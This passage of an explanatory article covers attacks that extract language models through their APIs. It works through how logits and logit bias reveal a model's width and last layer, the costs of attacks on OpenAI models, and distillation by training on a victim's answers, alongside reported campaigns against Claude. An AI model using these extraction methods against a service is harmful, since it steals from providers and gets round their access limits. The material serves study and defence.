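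Most of the relevant work from 2026 gives the attacker more access than a customer has, or simplifies the model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a single feed-forward block removed from its model. The attacker chooses the block's inputs and sees its outputs. In a complete transformer, earlier layers produce those inputs and later layers transform the outputs, and the experiments don't deal with either.

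In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues study how an attacker could recover attention weights from outputs. They call their setting somewhat simplified and see no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this theory to layers with several attention heads, which calculate separate averages in parallel.

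An attacker who can see a model's internal values can recover much more of it. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who takes part in a protected computation and sees these values in shuffled order. The values give linear equations for the weights of each layer. The number of queries must be at least four times the model's width, or about 16,400 for a width of 4,096. An ordinary customer never sees such values. The power-consumption attack in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* also needs more than a customer's access. According to the paper, that attack is unlikely to scale to large language models because the number of readings seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers.

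As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack that calculates all the weights of a large language model from the answers that an ordinary service returns.

### How logits reveal the model's width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues avoided these obstacles by starting at the output. Whatever the rest of the model does with a prompt *p*, it ends with a hidden vector *g(p)* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to get one logit for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary:

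$$z = W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each of its 32,000 logits is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 numbers.

A model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows what this reveals. The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table:

| Token | Row of *W* | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
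|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ran | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| the | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The hidden vectors behind these answers are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 5). In every row, the third answer equals three times the first minus the second. Any further answer will also be a combination of the first two, because at most two vectors with two entries each can be independent. The number of independent answers, called the rank, stops growing at 2, so the attacker learns that the width is 2.

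When the numbers are rounded, no answer is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. For the three answers above, the strengths are 15.3, 7.5 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number, but the strengths would still drop sharply after the second.

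Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this method of estimating a model's width on six open models with up to 65 billion parameters. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because its hidden vectors use only 757 dimensions.

### Recovering the last layer

The attacker can also recover the last layer from the same answers. In the toy model, the attacker can use the first two answers as the columns of a copy of *W*, which then has the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 5). If the hidden vector for prompt 3 is changed from (0, 5) to (3, −1) to match this copy, the logit for "the" is still 5 · 3 − 5 · 1 = 10, and the other four logits are also unchanged.

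The copy equals *WG*, where

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker can't determine *G* from the answers, because the opposite change to the hidden vectors can offset any change to the last layer's coordinates. The singular value decomposition gives a copy of the same form but uses all the answers at once, which reduces the effect of rounding. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues show that an attacker could in principle narrow *G* down to a rotation or reflection, which would remove about half of the unknown numbers, but they have no efficient method for doing so.

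### From partial answers to full logits

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's service returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens to make the model use them more or less often.

Together, these two features were enough. Suppose the toy model returns only its two highest log probabilities, and the attacker wants the logit of "ran" for prompt 1. A bias of 10 moves "ran" to the top, and the service returns −0.008 for "ran" and −5.008 for "the". Both values contain the same unknown constant, so the attacker subtracts one from the other and then corrects for the bias. If $y$ stands for a log probability, $R$ for the reference token "the" and $B$ for the bias, the difference between the two logits is

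$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B = -5.008 + 0.008 + 10 = 5.$$

(The paper prints −*B*, which appears to be a mistake.) With five log probabilities per answer, each query gives four logits relative to the reference token, accurate to about 23 bits. The attacker needs about as many logits as the last layer has weights, so the attack takes roughly a quarter of a query per weight.

The attack still worked when the probabilities were hidden, as long as customers could set a bias for each token. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then use the bias required to work out how far the token's logit was below the highest logit. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit and was accurate to 18 bits.

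### What the attack cost, and how providers responded

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked five of the company's models that were available in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
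| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage. With the best *G*, the typical error per weight was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. They then deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time.

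OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defenses include removing the logit bias, or refusing queries that combine it with log probabilities, because access to both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. An owner can also disguise the model's width by appending random numbers to the hidden vector and matching columns to the last layer. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide.

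The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The width often gives a rough idea of a model's size, but the attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, the attention weights or the training data. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it to the preceding layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered.

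### Training a copy on written answers

A learning-based attack on a language model needs no special features of the service. The attacker collects prompts, saves the victim's written answers and uses them to fine-tune another language model, which means training it further from its existing weights. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard method when the victim returns only text. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the copy trains by minimising

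$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where *q* is the probability that the copy gives to the victim's next token. Every token in the answer is a training example, so one query can supply hundreds of them.

At each position, the attacker sees one token instead of a full list of probabilities. If the victim model gives "cat" a probability of 0.705, "dog" 0.259 and "horse" 0.035, it writes "dog" about one time in four, and training on that answer moves the copy towards predicting only "dog". Over many such answers, the training updates average out to those the attacker would get from the full probabilities, provided that the service draws its tokens from those probabilities unchanged. Text is therefore a noisy substitute for probabilities, but it carries more information than the answers of a label-only classifier, which always name the most likely class.

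An attacker who has the victim's probabilities can also correct the copy's own writing token by token. *EvoOPD* (2026) proposes a substitute for cases where the victim returns only text. The attacker asks the victim to comment on and correct the copy's answers, then uses this feedback to guide the copy's training. Because some comments are more useful than others, the method also adapts what the attacker asks for. Other attackers may ask the victim for grades. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers to provide rewards for training.

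### What carries over to the copy

Because an answer can sound like the victim's and still be wrong, Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, proposes a stricter test than similar wording. A copy passes if no program from a stated class, with limited queries and computing time, can tell its answers from the victim's much better than by guessing. Like a fidelity figure, the result applies only to a stated set of prompts. After Hasan fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models, their answers were closer in meaning to the victim's and harder to tell apart from them, but some differences were still detectable. These results don't show which abilities the copies gained.

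Anthropic makes stronger claims about abilities in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says its own research found large gains in coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work, where a model uses tools to complete tasks in several steps. These gains reportedly took fewer exchanges than the campaigns it had detected. It also reports that distillation can help a copy acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training text contains little on those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over.

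The last point is plausible, because text about coding contains few examples of refusing dangerous requests for a copy to learn from. But the report doesn't include the experiments behind these claims, so readers can't tell how large the gains were or how much the copies could do before training.

### The laboratories' reports of large-scale distillation

The dispute over distillation is about training on a competitor's model without permission. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that in February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the abilities of American models. Google said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

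Anthropic gave numbers. On 23 February it attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and 150,000 from DeepSeek. In a letter to US lawmakers in June, it attributed another 28.8 million, between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Alibaba. Its September report gives larger figures. The daily averages are arithmetic from the published totals and treat "May to July" as three full months:

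| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

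The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax, without giving totals. It says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which a count of a laboratory's own queries would not include.

The exchange totals measure how heavily companies allegedly used Claude, but not how much text went into their models. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its replies and kept at least some of the replies for training. It also says that over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its roughly three million exchanges to clean text it had already collected.

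### Replies and independent checks

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the June letter. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

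Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse the same American companies of training on others' work without permission. Those accusations bear on whether the companies' complaint is fair, but they don't settle whether the campaigns took place.

Anthropic says it used network addresses, account data and technical infrastructure to identify the laboratories in its February report, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. In it, according to CyberScoop, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The advisory gives the accusations official support, but no outside body appears to have audited Anthropic's totals.

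It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the accused companies' models. Anthropic, which competes with these companies, argues that their advances depend in significant part on American models, and uses this argument to defend export controls on advanced chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Measuring it for a single model would require training that model again without the victim's answers and comparing the two versions.

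### Comparing the two on language models

| | Calculating the last layer | Training on written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Under 40 million for babbage, an estimated 400 million at most for GPT-3.5 | 150,000 to 151 million exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic reported |
| What one query returns | Up to five log probabilities | A whole written answer |
| What the attacker needs | A logit bias, preferably with log probabilities | Ordinary text answers |
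| What the attacker gains | The width and the last layer, up to a change of coordinates | Training text for a working model |
| Aim | Reconnaissance | Theft |

The numbers of queries overlap, but a query in the second column can return hundreds of tokens and cost far more.

A recovered last layer could, in principle, help with training, because an attacker would need fewer queries to get the model's probabilities. In the toy model, an attacker who knows the layer needs only the logits of "cat" and "dog" to calculate the other three. For a model with LLaMA's 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, knowing the layer would reduce the number of queries needed for a full set of probabilities from about 8,000 to about 1,000 for each position in the text. A 500-token answer would still take about half a million queries, whereas an attacker who trains on text gets the whole answer with one query.
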